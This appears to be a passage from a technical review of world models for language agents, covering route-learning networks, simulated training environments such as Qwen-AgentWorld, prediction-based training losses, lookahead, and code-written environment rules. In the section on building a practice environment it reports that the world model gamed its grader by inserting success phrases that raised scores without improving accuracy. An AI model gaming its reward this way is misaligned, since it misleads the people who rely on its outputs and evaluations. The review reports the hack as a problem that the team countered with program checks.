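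The network made most of its mistakes because it lost track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, and on long trips the pattern for the true location can weaken until the network acts as if it were somewhere else. This was more likely on the test trips, which typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct location after every move, the share of trips without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with frequent detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

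The networks trained on shortest routes really did have poor maps:

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid trips with random detours at 10% of turns | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

When there were no detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The network internally represented the direction to its destination, and apparently this and other regularities in the routes were enough to produce short routes. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues. Reaching one destination is a goal of depth 1, for which their theorem gives no useful bound, and the network was no longer competent as soon as the task changed.

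Much of language models' training text resembles the shortest routes, because it records people who mostly knew what they were doing and made few mistakes. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models can simulate text environments, but that their reliability depends on how much of the relevant behaviour their training covers. Reward training exposes a model to its own mistakes, which may help indirectly.

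The taxi studies also give reason not to judge a model only by its behaviour. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle in their test but scored only 0.21 on compression. That score might reflect a poor understanding of the puzzles or difficulty applying a good one, as in the random-walk network.

### Whether language models are world models by definition

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that we can classify language models as a special case of world models without looking inside them. A world model has states, actions and a transition function. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. World models therefore generalise language models instead of replacing them.

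The mapping is valid, but it doesn't establish anything about what a language model has learned. The transition function is a fixed rule that adds a token to the text, and it would be the same for a program that produced random tokens. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. In the server example, the rule predicts that the words "clear the cache" will appear in the text after the agent writes them, but not whether the disk will have more space.

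A better case starts from whole commands and the server's replies, which a language model also learns to predict. Experiments are needed to determine whether those predictions are accurate. Zhu notes that explicit training on the results of actions can improve them further.

Dubois also cites evidence from inside networks, including the Othello network and linear representations of geography and time in the language model Llama-2. This is a fair reply to LeCun's claim that language models predict words and not the world, because a network that outputs only tokens can still represent the situation those tokens describe. But this evidence supports only the weaker sense of "world model", a representation of the present state.

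The paper's more useful claim is that a continuous range of methods connects next-token prediction to JEPA. Along this range, a network can predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next latent state, and finally the latent state that follows an action in the outside world. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) supports the connection by showing that next-token prediction already has the form of a JEPA that pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. It also suggests that this pairing has a weakness, because both parts share their author's wording and style and the network may devote capacity to these instead of to the scene described.

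There is some evidence that moving along this range improves a network's internal model. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small taxi networks trained on random walks, one of which also learned to predict its own next latent state. They could recover 94.8% of the street connections they tested from that network's activations, and 81.9% from the other's. The extra training used only the same routes.

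Dubois expects the last step to be much harder because it needs records of actions and their results, and estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. That may overstate the difficulty, since *V-JEPA 2* and Dreamer 4 both needed only modest amounts of data with recorded actions. Software agents also produce records of commands and results whenever they work, so scarcity should be less of a problem for them.

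## World models in the training of language agents

Developers can train a language world model on the records that software agents produce, then have an agent practise in it. They can also teach the agent to predict results, or have it consult a prediction before it acts. All three methods have raised agents' scores. But most of them also give the agent more data or computation, which alone might have raised the scores, and most of the experiments used models far smaller than the best available.

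### Building a practice environment

The Qwen team at Alibaba built a language world model, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), even though engineers can often copy a software environment instead. The team gives two reasons that don't depend on cost. Outsiders can't copy a company's private system, and developers can instruct a language world model to behave in ways that a real system rarely does, such as returning half the results or failing in the middle of a batch of changes.

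The model has two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion weights. Both predict the responses of terminals, software projects, search engines and other tools. They also predict Android, web and desktop interfaces, which they represent as text. The team drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained the model in three stages:

1. Continued pretraining taught it to predict environments' responses, along with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. The loss mostly ignored responses that merely repeated the agent's command, because they teach little.
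2. Supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples taught it to reason about an action before predicting the response.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples rewarded accurate predictions.

In the last stage, another language model graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples, a program also checked whether the prediction was correct. The world model learned to hack this reward by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised its grades without making the predictions more accurate. The team countered this partly with the program checks, which such phrases can't affect.

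In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what such rewards add. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights to predict the next state of text games, then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A second version used a task-specific reward.

| Model | Accuracy when the action changes nothing | Accuracy when the action changes the state | Overall accuracy |
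| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With a reward of 0 or 1 | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With the task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The better reward nearly doubled overall prediction accuracy, but most of the gain came from actions that changed nothing. Accuracy rose by only nine or ten points for actions that did change something, which are the ones an agent needs to predict when deciding whether to delete a folder.

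To score Qwen-AgentWorld, its developers collected 2,170 real responses to strong agents' actions and had GPT-5.2 compare each one with the model's prediction. File contents had to match exactly, but a process number only had to be plausible. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 for the model it started from. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.3, so specialised training gave Qwen-AgentWorld only a small lead over the best general models. Every model did worst on web search, where the highest score was 37.8.

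### Results of simulated practice

The more important test is whether practice in the simulator makes agents better at real tasks. The Qwen team trained agents with 35 billion weights by reinforcement learning inside the larger simulator. In some runs, the team also gave the simulator control instructions for how to respond at each turn.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before practice | Plain simulation | Controlled simulation |
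| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital work, such as email and scheduling | 65.4 | 69.7 | Not reported |
| QwenClawBench | Similar work | 47.9 | 55.0 | Not reported |
| Tool Decathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | Tasks that need many tool calls | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

For the first two benchmarks, the team turned a small number of real sessions into 4,000 simulated environments. Extra practice alone doesn't explain the gains. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, acted as the simulator instead, Claw-Eval rose only to 66.7 and QwenClawBench didn't rise. Qwen3.6-Plus had also scored lower as a predictor, at 50.8, so agents learned more from the better simulator. However, no agent in this comparison practised in the real software, so the results don't show whether the simulator was an adequate replacement.

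On Tool Decathlon, practice in the simulator helped only when the simulator was given control instructions. These described the hidden state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, and specified when the simulator should introduce errors or withhold results. The team wrote them from sessions in which strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, had completed tasks in real environments. The instructions therefore gave the simulator more accurate information and also made the agent's tests harder. The results don't separate these two effects, so some of the gain may come from the additional real data.

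The team did compare simulated with real practice on web search. For the simulated practice, it created 1,000 fictional worlds, such as one with an invented ranking of the smartphone market in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it won't mistake the simulator's inventions for facts about the real world. The team tested agents on WideSearch, a benchmark in which they fill in tables with information from the real web. Simulated practice raised the 35-billion-weight agent's score from 34.0% to 50.3%. An agent that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6% over the same 60 training steps.

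This result is good evidence that developers can use a simulator to teach a particular skill, but it doesn't show that a predicted search engine is better than a real one. The control instructions told the simulator to "tease information without fully answering" in its search results, so the agent had to open pages to find the rest. That agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent with the live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5. A live engine with shortened results might have taught the same habit. The two agents must also have practised on different questions, because a live engine can't answer questions about fictional worlds.

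The largest agent trained this way had 397 billion weights, and its WideSearch score rose from 70.1% to 74.0%. That closed about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score, compared with a quarter for the smaller agent. The experiments show that the method still helps a large open model, but they didn't test it on the strongest proprietary models.

### Checking the simulator against reality

An agent may succeed in a simulator through actions that would fail in the real environment. Researchers can test for this by replaying the agent's actions there. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, ran this test on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Their agent succeeded in 93% of tasks in the real game. When they prompted a language model to simulate the game, the agent succeeded in 97% of tasks, but only 3% of its action sequences worked when replayed in the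 real game.

In one case, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model responded as if the command had worked, and its later responses were consistent with this mistake. The agent then finished the task in a state that the real game had never reached.

Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, did much better without training the language model. It compiles recorded sessions, 40 of them for ALFWorld, into a reference on how the environment behaves. A world-model agent consults this reference and keeps a separate record of the current state, and a program checks each proposed change to that record. The agent playing in the simulation succeeded in 88% of tasks, and 85% of its action sequences worked when replayed in the real game. On SciWorld, a text game about laboratory experiments, the replay rate rose from 45% to 60%, compared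 with 85% when the agent played the real game directly. Long and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the simulation and did not train agents in it.

Training a world model on the environment also makes replay more reliable. *From Word to World* trained a model with 7 billion weights on 40,000 recorded sessions of ALFWorld and 70,000 of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The paper divided each agent's success rate in replay by its success rate in the real environment. This ratio averaged 0.96 for ALFWorld but 0.67 for WebShop, where the world model couldn't predict which products a search would return. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

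In the same project, fine-tuning an agent on 1,000 successful simulated SciWorld sessions worked as well as fine-tuning it on 1,000 real ones. But the world model had learned from 40,000 real sessions, so it saves data only if developers reuse it many times or already have recordings of real sessions.

It also matters which agents' sessions the world model is trained on. A SciWorld model trained only on GPT-4o's sessions was a poor simulator for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose replay ratio was 0.49. Training on the same number of sessions from four agents raised it to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four. Using only a strong agent's sessions is a problem for reward training in a simulator, because an agent early in training makes mistakes that those sessions don't contain.

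### Predicting the results of research

Predictions are most attractive when getting the real result is slow and expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing one proposal can take 45 GPU-hours. They calculated that a typical reinforcement-learning run would need to score 25,600 proposals, which would cost more than $16 million.

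They instead gave GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, the results of 100 real experiments and had it predict how much each new proposal would help. They used these predictions as rewards to train Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-weight model. Three times during training, they ran some of the proposals GPT-6 Sol had rated highest and gave it the results, bringing the total to 200 experiments. GPT-6 Sol predicted only the size of the improvement, so it worked more like a reward model than a simulator that an agent can explore.

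The researchers then carried out the trained model's proposals on new tasks. The table gives the average reduction in loss for ordinary language models, which generate text one token after another:

| Source of the proposals | Real experiments used | Average gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned on the successful experiments | 300 | −23.0 |
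| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with the experiments in its context | 300 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predicted rewards | 200 | 17.1 |

The model trained on predictions performed best, even though it used fewer real experiments than the methods that used 300. It cost $56,100 including reinforcement learning, while the 300 experiments alone cost $60,000, so more data or a bigger budget can't explain its lead. It also outperformed GPT-6 Sol, whose predictions it was trained on, which suggests that judging a proposal is easier than thinking of one.

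Real experiments during training were essential to keeping the predictions useful. When GPT-6 Sol had only the first 100 records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, below the 50% expected by chance, as training increasingly favoured proposals that it overrated. With regular updates, accuracy stayed above 60%. Adding 100 randomly chosen experiments at the start instead, for the same total of 200, produced a gain of 14.8.

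This is the best-controlled evidence for training on predicted results, and it used a much stronger predictor than most other experiments. The model being trained was still far smaller than the best models, and real rewards were too expensive for a direct comparison.

### Prediction as an extra lesson for the agent

Developers can also teach the agent itself to predict what its actions will do, without using a separate simulator. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with demonstrations by experts. At each step, their model proposed other actions, and they carried these out and recorded the results. The model learned first to predict the results and then to imitate the experts. This required no rewards, which is useful on websites that don't report whether the agent filled in a form correctly.

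With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, success rose from 47.3% with imitation alone to 58.6% on WebShop, and from 80.5% to 85.9% on ALFWorld. The method improved all three models tested in all eight environments, although some gains were only about a point. When Zhang and colleagues then trained the agents with GRPO for the same number of steps in three environments, the agents that had learned to predict performed better at the end.

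Both methods used the same number of training steps, but prediction used much more data, since the recorded alternatives can outnumber the demonstrations by ten to one. The researchers also trained an agent to prefer the expert's action to the same alternatives without showing it the results, which helps separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of seeing what the actions did. This agent reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, roughly half of the gain from prediction. The other half may come from knowing the actions' results. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of those results, because the preference training broke down after a few dozen steps and the researchers used the best version from before that point.

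Ordinary next-token training penalises a model for predicting "the folder is gone" when the actual response is "the folder no longer exists", even though the two mean the same thing. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns the predicted and actual responses into vectors, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if these are close enough and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the agent on this reward, and a second round of training then uses a reward based on whether it completes its tasks.

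| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench (customer service) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task rewards only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Word-for-word prediction, then task rewards | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The second and third rows used the same recorded interactions, so the extra data can't explain the difference between them. Computation might explain part of it, because RWML adds a round of reinforcement learning in which the agent practises reasoning, while word-for-word training includes no reasoning.

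The same doubt applies to a larger experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Reinforcement learning on prediction alone raised a 35-billion-weight agent from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair. The agent also improved from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, although its prediction training included no tasks of that kind. This transfer is impressive because the training consisted of single predictions without any tool use. To show that prediction was responsible, the team would need to compare this training with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task.

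### Learning to act and predict from the same attempts

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, avoid the additional stage by using the responses that standard reward training masks. Their method, PaW, adds a loss for predicting them:

loss = L_RL + λ × L_WM

L_RL is the usual reward-training loss, and L_WM is the loss on the tokens of the environment's responses. PaW applies L_WM only after actions the model was relatively uncertain about, because the model learns less from routine actions. It also replaces the usual −log p with 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token, and ignores tokens that the model predicts confidently.

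Changing the loss from −log p to 1 − p keeps random details from dominating the training. Suppose a server's output includes an unpredictable process number, and the model gave it a probability of 0.001. With −log p, the gradient for that token's score has size 1 − p = 0.999. With 1 − p, it has size p × (1 − p), or about 0.001, so the token has almost no effect on training.

The weight λ depends on how well the agent is doing:

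λ = 1 − (average return of the group / highest possible return)

If all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO learns nothing from them, and λ is 1, which gives prediction its full weight. If seven of the eight succeed, λ falls to 0.125 and the reward has more influence.

PaW requires no additional attempts and no separate model, and the finished agent acts exactly as it would without it. Lu and colleagues tested it with GRPO and with GiGPO, a stronger variant that also compares actions taken in the same situation:

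| Model size | Reward training | ALFWorld, without and with PaW | Share of failures removed | WebShop, without and with PaW | Share of failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 70.0%, 77.9% | 26% | 60.6%, 68.6% | 20% |
| 1.5 billion | GiGPO | 87.6%, 90.4% | 23% | 66.2%, 75.3% | 27% |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6%, 80.6% | 13% | 66.5%, 70.5% | 12% |
| 7 billion | GiGPO | 90.8%, 91.8% | 11% | 73.8%, 76.7% | 11% |

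Each pair of agents had the same opportunity to interact with the environment, so this is fairly strong evidence that standard reward training discards useful information.

### Why the gain shrinks

On ALFWorld, PaW's gain falls from 7.9 points for the smaller model with GRPO to one point for the larger model with GiGPO. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, because an agent that already succeeds 90.8% of the time has little room to improve. Comparing the share of failures removed accounts for this. PaW removed 20% to 27% of the smaller model's failures but only 11% to 13% of the larger model's. These shares were similar with GRPO and GiGPO, so PaW became less effective because the model was larger, not because the reward-training method was better.

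The larger model may have learned more about how kitchens and online shops work from pretraining. If so, the strongest models would probably gain very little from extra prediction training in such simple environments. They might still gain in environments that pretraining doesn't cover, such as a company's private software.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest gains may be noise. In the RWML experiments, a 7-billion-weight model trained with GRPO scored 81.0% on ALFWorld, with a spread of 1.6 points over three runs. Lu and colleagues reported 77.6% for the same model and method. This 3.4-point difference between the baselines may partly reflect different test tasks, but it is larger than PaW's gain at that size.

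The benefit of prediction seems to depend on the task as well as on the size of the model. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, trained agents to answer questions with a search tool. Adding their version of prediction to GRPO raised accuracy on questions that need a single fact by 1.1 points for a 1.7-billion-weight model and 4.2 points for an 8-billion-weight model. On questions that combine several facts, the gains were 3.2 and 4.7 points. But on WebShop, the larger model gained less, as it did with PaW. Zhang and colleagues found that their method still outperformed imitation on web tasks with a 70-billion-weight model.

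It also depends on what the agent has to predict. Many sentences on a page of search results are irrelevant to the question. Ran and colleagues split each response into sentences or sections of a page. They scored each part by how probable the agent's actual next step was given that part alone, and trained the agent to predict only the high-scoring parts. If the server agent moved a backup after reading a long disk report, this method would probably keep the line about the backup and drop the timestamps.

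They compared selective prediction with ECHO, which trains the agent to predict complete responses. On questions that combine several facts, the smaller model reached 18.9% accuracy with GRPO alone, 17.7% with ECHO and 22.1% with selective prediction. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, however, ECHO roughly doubled an agent's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It makes sense that complete prediction works better for terminals, because a terminal's output, unlike the text of an encyclopedia article, is largely a consequence of the command.

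Selective prediction takes more compute than PaW because the model has to score every part of every response during training. But the comparison with ECHO shows that predicting some parts of a response can make the agent worse. This limits the argument that agents learn more from observations than from rewards because observations contain more bits.

### Looking ahead before acting

An agent can also use predictions when choosing an action, as MuZero does. In RAP, a system from 2023, the same language model proposes steps and predicts their results, and a tree search looks for the best path. In WebDreamer, a language model describes what would probably happen after each possible click, and the agent picks the click with the most promising description. Imagine-then-Plan, from 2026, predicts several steps ahead and varies the number of steps with the situation. All three use extra computation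 for each decision, so a fair comparison would give an ordinary agent the same amount of computation for longer reasoning or more attempts.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to check only the actions the agent already intends to take. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, calls this using the world model as a verifier. The verifier can block an action, rank several actions or prompt the agent for a new one. For example, the software-repair system SWE-World generates simulated test reports for several possible fixes and runs the computationally intensive real tests only on the fix with the best report.

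*From Word to World* tested such checks on WebShop, where buying a product ends the task and can't be undone. Before each purchase, the world model predicted whether it would complete the task successfully. The agent went ahead only if the answer was yes, and otherwise continued shopping. The researchers varied the maximum number of checks:

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
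| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents in the experiment improved, but the two strongest gained at most four points. If the success rates come from 100 to 200 tasks, as the round percentages suggest, a gain that small could be due to chance. GPT-4o kept improving up to 50 checks, perhaps because the world model was trained on GPT-4o's own sessions and was most accurate for its behaviour. Several other agents did worse with many checks than with a few. The researchers explain that repeated checks change the text in the agent's context, which changes the agent's behaviour until the world model's predictions are no longer accurate.

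The world model had also learned from 70,000 WebShop sessions that the agents had never seen, so the checks gave them information about the shop as well as a chance to look ahead. Agents might have improved even if they had only had to reconsider before each purchase. The experiment compared checked agents only with unchecked ones, so it can't separate these explanations. It is more relevant to capable agents than most lookahead experiments because it included leading models of 2025, but those models are now more than a year old.

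Wu and colleagues tested full lookahead on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. DeepSeek-V3 proposed several actions, a world model with 1.5 billion weights predicted their results, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the predictions. The agent completed 12.1% of tasks with the fine-tuned world model and 14.3% after reward training had made the world model's predictions more accurate. It did the same kind of search in both cases, so the difference suggests that better predictions help. The comparison didn't include an agent without lookahead, so it doesn't show whether lookahead itself was worthwhile.

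Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help an agent that knows little about its environment. When Zhang and colleagues made an 8-billion-weight model reason at greater length before acting, its success rate rose only from 25.0% to 28.4% on ALFWorld and from zero to 1.6% on WebShop. Stronger models may well benefit more, but this result suggests that the content of the predictions matters as well as the time spent on them.

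Some agents already predict the results of their actions as they reason. The Qwen team examined the reasoning of its 35-billion-parameter agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that it sometimes predicted the terminal's response before running a command. Those predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before the agent's training on prediction and 78.3% afterwards.

In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking the address, and it kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the address first, added the address to the server's known recipients and completed the task.

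The example shows how better predictions can lead to better actions without a separate planner. It doesn't prove that better predictions raised the benchmark scores, since the same training may have improved the agent's reasoning in other ways. It also suggests why a separate world model might add less to the strongest agents, which already reason at length before they act.

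## Agents that read or write the rules of their environment as code

An agent that programs well can write its policy as an ordinary program, or write the environment's rules as a program and plan with them. Either way, it needs no reward training on the task and no neural world model.

### Writing a policy from source code

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use the model GPT-6 Astra to write policies for games and simulated control tasks. They gave Codex the source code of these environments, which specifies how actions change the state, what earns reward, what the agent observes and when an episode ends.

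Codex read the code, wrote a first program and tried it for a few dozen episodes. If the results looked good, it extended the test to 100 episodes. Otherwise it studied the failures and revised the program. For example, an early program for a two-legged walker let the torso get ahead of the supporting foot, and the walker fell. Codex lowered a speed threshold in two of the rules from 0.29 to 0.22, and the walker then stayed upright to the end of a 1,600-step run.

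Codex could use up to 1,600 episodes per task. The researchers then froze the version of the program with the best score over 100 episodes and tested it on new episodes. It ran without a language model and received the same observations as the agents it competed with.

The programs beat model-free agents in 15 of 16 tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, which the program won 85% of the time and the model-free agent 95%. Model-based agents scored higher than the programs in four tasks, including both versions of the walker. This table gives the number of environment steps each approach needed to reach a set score in four of the tasks:

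| Task | Model-free agent | Model-based agent | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door | Not reached | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Lunar lander without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

In every row except StarCraft, the model-based agent was DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. Codex's step count includes the 100-episode test, so most of its 1,789 steps on DoorKey were probably used to confirm that the program worked. In one coordination task with 25-step episodes, its count was exactly 2,500, which is the length of the test alone. The step counts don't include the cost of running Codex, which averaged $0.91 per task in the grid worlds and $26.17 in the coordination tasks.

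In other tasks, Codex had only recorded data and the source code, and could not run the environment. On average, it still beat six learning methods in mazes and kitchen tasks. But on a scale where 100 is an expert's score, its locomotion programs averaged 59.9, while the best learning method averaged 80.6. In fine manipulation with a robotic hand, the averages were 17.4 and 34.8. Codex chose one walking program partly because the program predicted the recorded actions well in promising situations, yet the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 test episodes. The experiment's rules barred Codex from training neural networks, which all six competing methods used, and this may explain part of the gap.

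### What the source code contributed

DreamerV3 had to discover by trial that the door in DoorKey needs a key, whereas Codex could read this in the code. The large differences in steps therefore partly measure how much it helps to start with the rules. To separate this advantage from Codex's other strengths, Zhang and colleagues also had it write programs from only a task description, documentation of the interface and its own test results:

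| Task | Model-free agent | Codex without source code | Codex with source code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| StarCraft, eight marines against nine | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| Lunar lander with wind (return) | 148.4 | 280.8 | 277.6 |
| Two-legged walker (return) | 208.8 | 236.0 | 295.6 |

Codex scored higher with the source code in eight of the 16 tasks, lower in three and the same in five. Even without it, Codex beat the model-free agents in 15, so reading the rules can't explain most of its lead over them. Much of the rest probably comes from what GPT-6 Astra had already learned, since the benchmarks are public and its training data may well have included their code. The study shows that developers can sometimes avoid reward training for each new task, but much of the model's programming skill probably came from reward training. A newly invented environment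 would be a better test of how much Codex learns from source code.

The environment's source code mattered more when Codex couldn't experiment. In a kitchen task with few complete demonstrations, its programs finished all four jobs in 92.3% of episodes when Codex had the source code and in 3.0% when it didn't. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had made progress, but not which object it had put in place. With the completion rules from the source code, Codex could identify the object and pick the right examples to imitate.

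### A simulator compiled from written rules

Sometimes the rules exist in plain language but not as code. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with an invented two-player game called Flux. The board starts as the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number remains, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

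A language model translated these rules into a Python simulator. Agents trained in the simulator for 30,000 games using Q-learning, with a table of about 3,000 positions per role. The trained agents then played 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose their moves from text. The trained agents won 79% of these games and the language models won 11%. The researchers attribute the remaining 10% to invalid moves.

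Alaswad and colleagues, who call their experiment an illustrative case study, suggest that the language models lost because they didn't keep an explicit record of the state. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The language models saw the current board on every turn, so they didn't need to remember it. The models also had no practice, while their opponents had been trained by reward over thousands of games.

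The game also required little planning, at least for the Amplifier. A simple one-move lookahead rule beat the trained Shrinker in all 1,000 games, while the language models won only 10% to 16% of their games in the same role. All three language models are old and had to choose moves without running the simulator. The more useful result is that a language model could turn written rules into a working simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a 2025 system that does this for other games and then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, so it doesn't need Flux's 30,000 practice games.

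### Inferring the rules from experience

If nobody has written down the rules, an agent can try to infer them. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. For the server, part of such a program might look like this:

```
if command == "delete backup":
    state.enough_space = True
    state.backup_exists = False
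```

The program has to meet two conditions. It must correctly predict every step the agent has recorded, and it must imply that some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. When a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the recorded step and corrects the code. The second condition makes the agent optimistic, because even if it has never freed any space, it must adopt a theory of how to do so. When the agent acts on that theory, it either succeeds or records a step that disproves the theory.

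The agent therefore can't fail forever. If the true rules are among the possible programs and the planner is optimal, it reaches its goal within

D × (K + 1) actions

where D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out some program that fits all the others. With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 220 actions.

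In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent wrote a usable program after 50 actions, whereas deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Despite its prior knowledge of Sokoban, GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it reasoned about each move directly. The researchers then added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned this rule too. Writing the program cost about $15, and afterwards the agent could play without the language model. It still couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, because planning was too hard even with the right rules.

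*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search to write and debug these programs, and *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines many small programs into one model.

WorldCoder receives the state as a list of objects and their positions, and assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state. It therefore couldn't represent that clearing the cache works only 80% of the time.

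### Rules about things the agent can't see

Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment whose full state the agent can't see. In their method, called Pinductor, a language model writes programs for the starting state, the effects of actions, the resulting observations and the reward.

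Pinductor can't check a program against the true state, so it keeps many guesses about that state. The program updates each guess after an action and predicts an observation from it. The guess then receives a weight proportional to

exp(−d / κ)

where d is the distance between the predicted and actual observations, and κ sets how much error to tolerate. Suppose half the guesses are that the server's backup is the only copy. The next observation matches their predictions exactly, but differs from the other half's by d = 1. With κ = 0.5, the other half's relative weight falls to 0.14, and the estimated probability that the backup is the only copy rises from 50% to 88%. A program scores well if its guesses predict the observations well, and the language model uses the score and the worst errors to revise it.

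Pinductor, with 10 demonstrations and 3 episodes of its own, did about as well overall as DreamerV3 with the same demonstrations and 1,000 episodes. The repeated testing and revision were essential. In a grid world with lava, the agent won 8% of episodes using a program written from a single request, compared with 83% using the full method.

Pinductor still needs people to specify which kinds of fact make up the state. It also did poorly in early tests on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some of its programs contained sensible equations of motion, but it struggled to find the right numbers for them. Results also vary from run to run. When the researchers sent the same request 50 times, only 36% of the replies contained an exactly correct model of a block-stacking task.

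### Meta's Code World Model

Meta uses the name Code World Model differently, for a language model with 32 billion weights that predicts what code will do (*CWM*, 2025). Its training data included more than 120 million Python functions, with the values of the local variables after each line ran. It also included 3 million successful and failed sessions in which software agents wrote or repaired code.

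This is a language world model, so people can read its predictions, but the rules behind them are in its weights. Meta hopes to develop it into a "neural debugger" that could jump ahead in a program or find inputs that lead to a given state. A Python interpreter already gives the exact result of running a program, so the model seems most useful for code that an agent can't run or hasn't finished writing.

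In a third system, *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the rules and state of a virtual world in code, and a learned video model turns them into images.

### What readable rules offer an inspector

An inspector could search the server program for `backup_exists` to find out whether it represents the backup. To check this in a latent state, researchers would need probes like those used on the Sokoban network. The inspector could also run the program on a situation that has never occurred, repeat the test exactly, and correct one rule without retraining.

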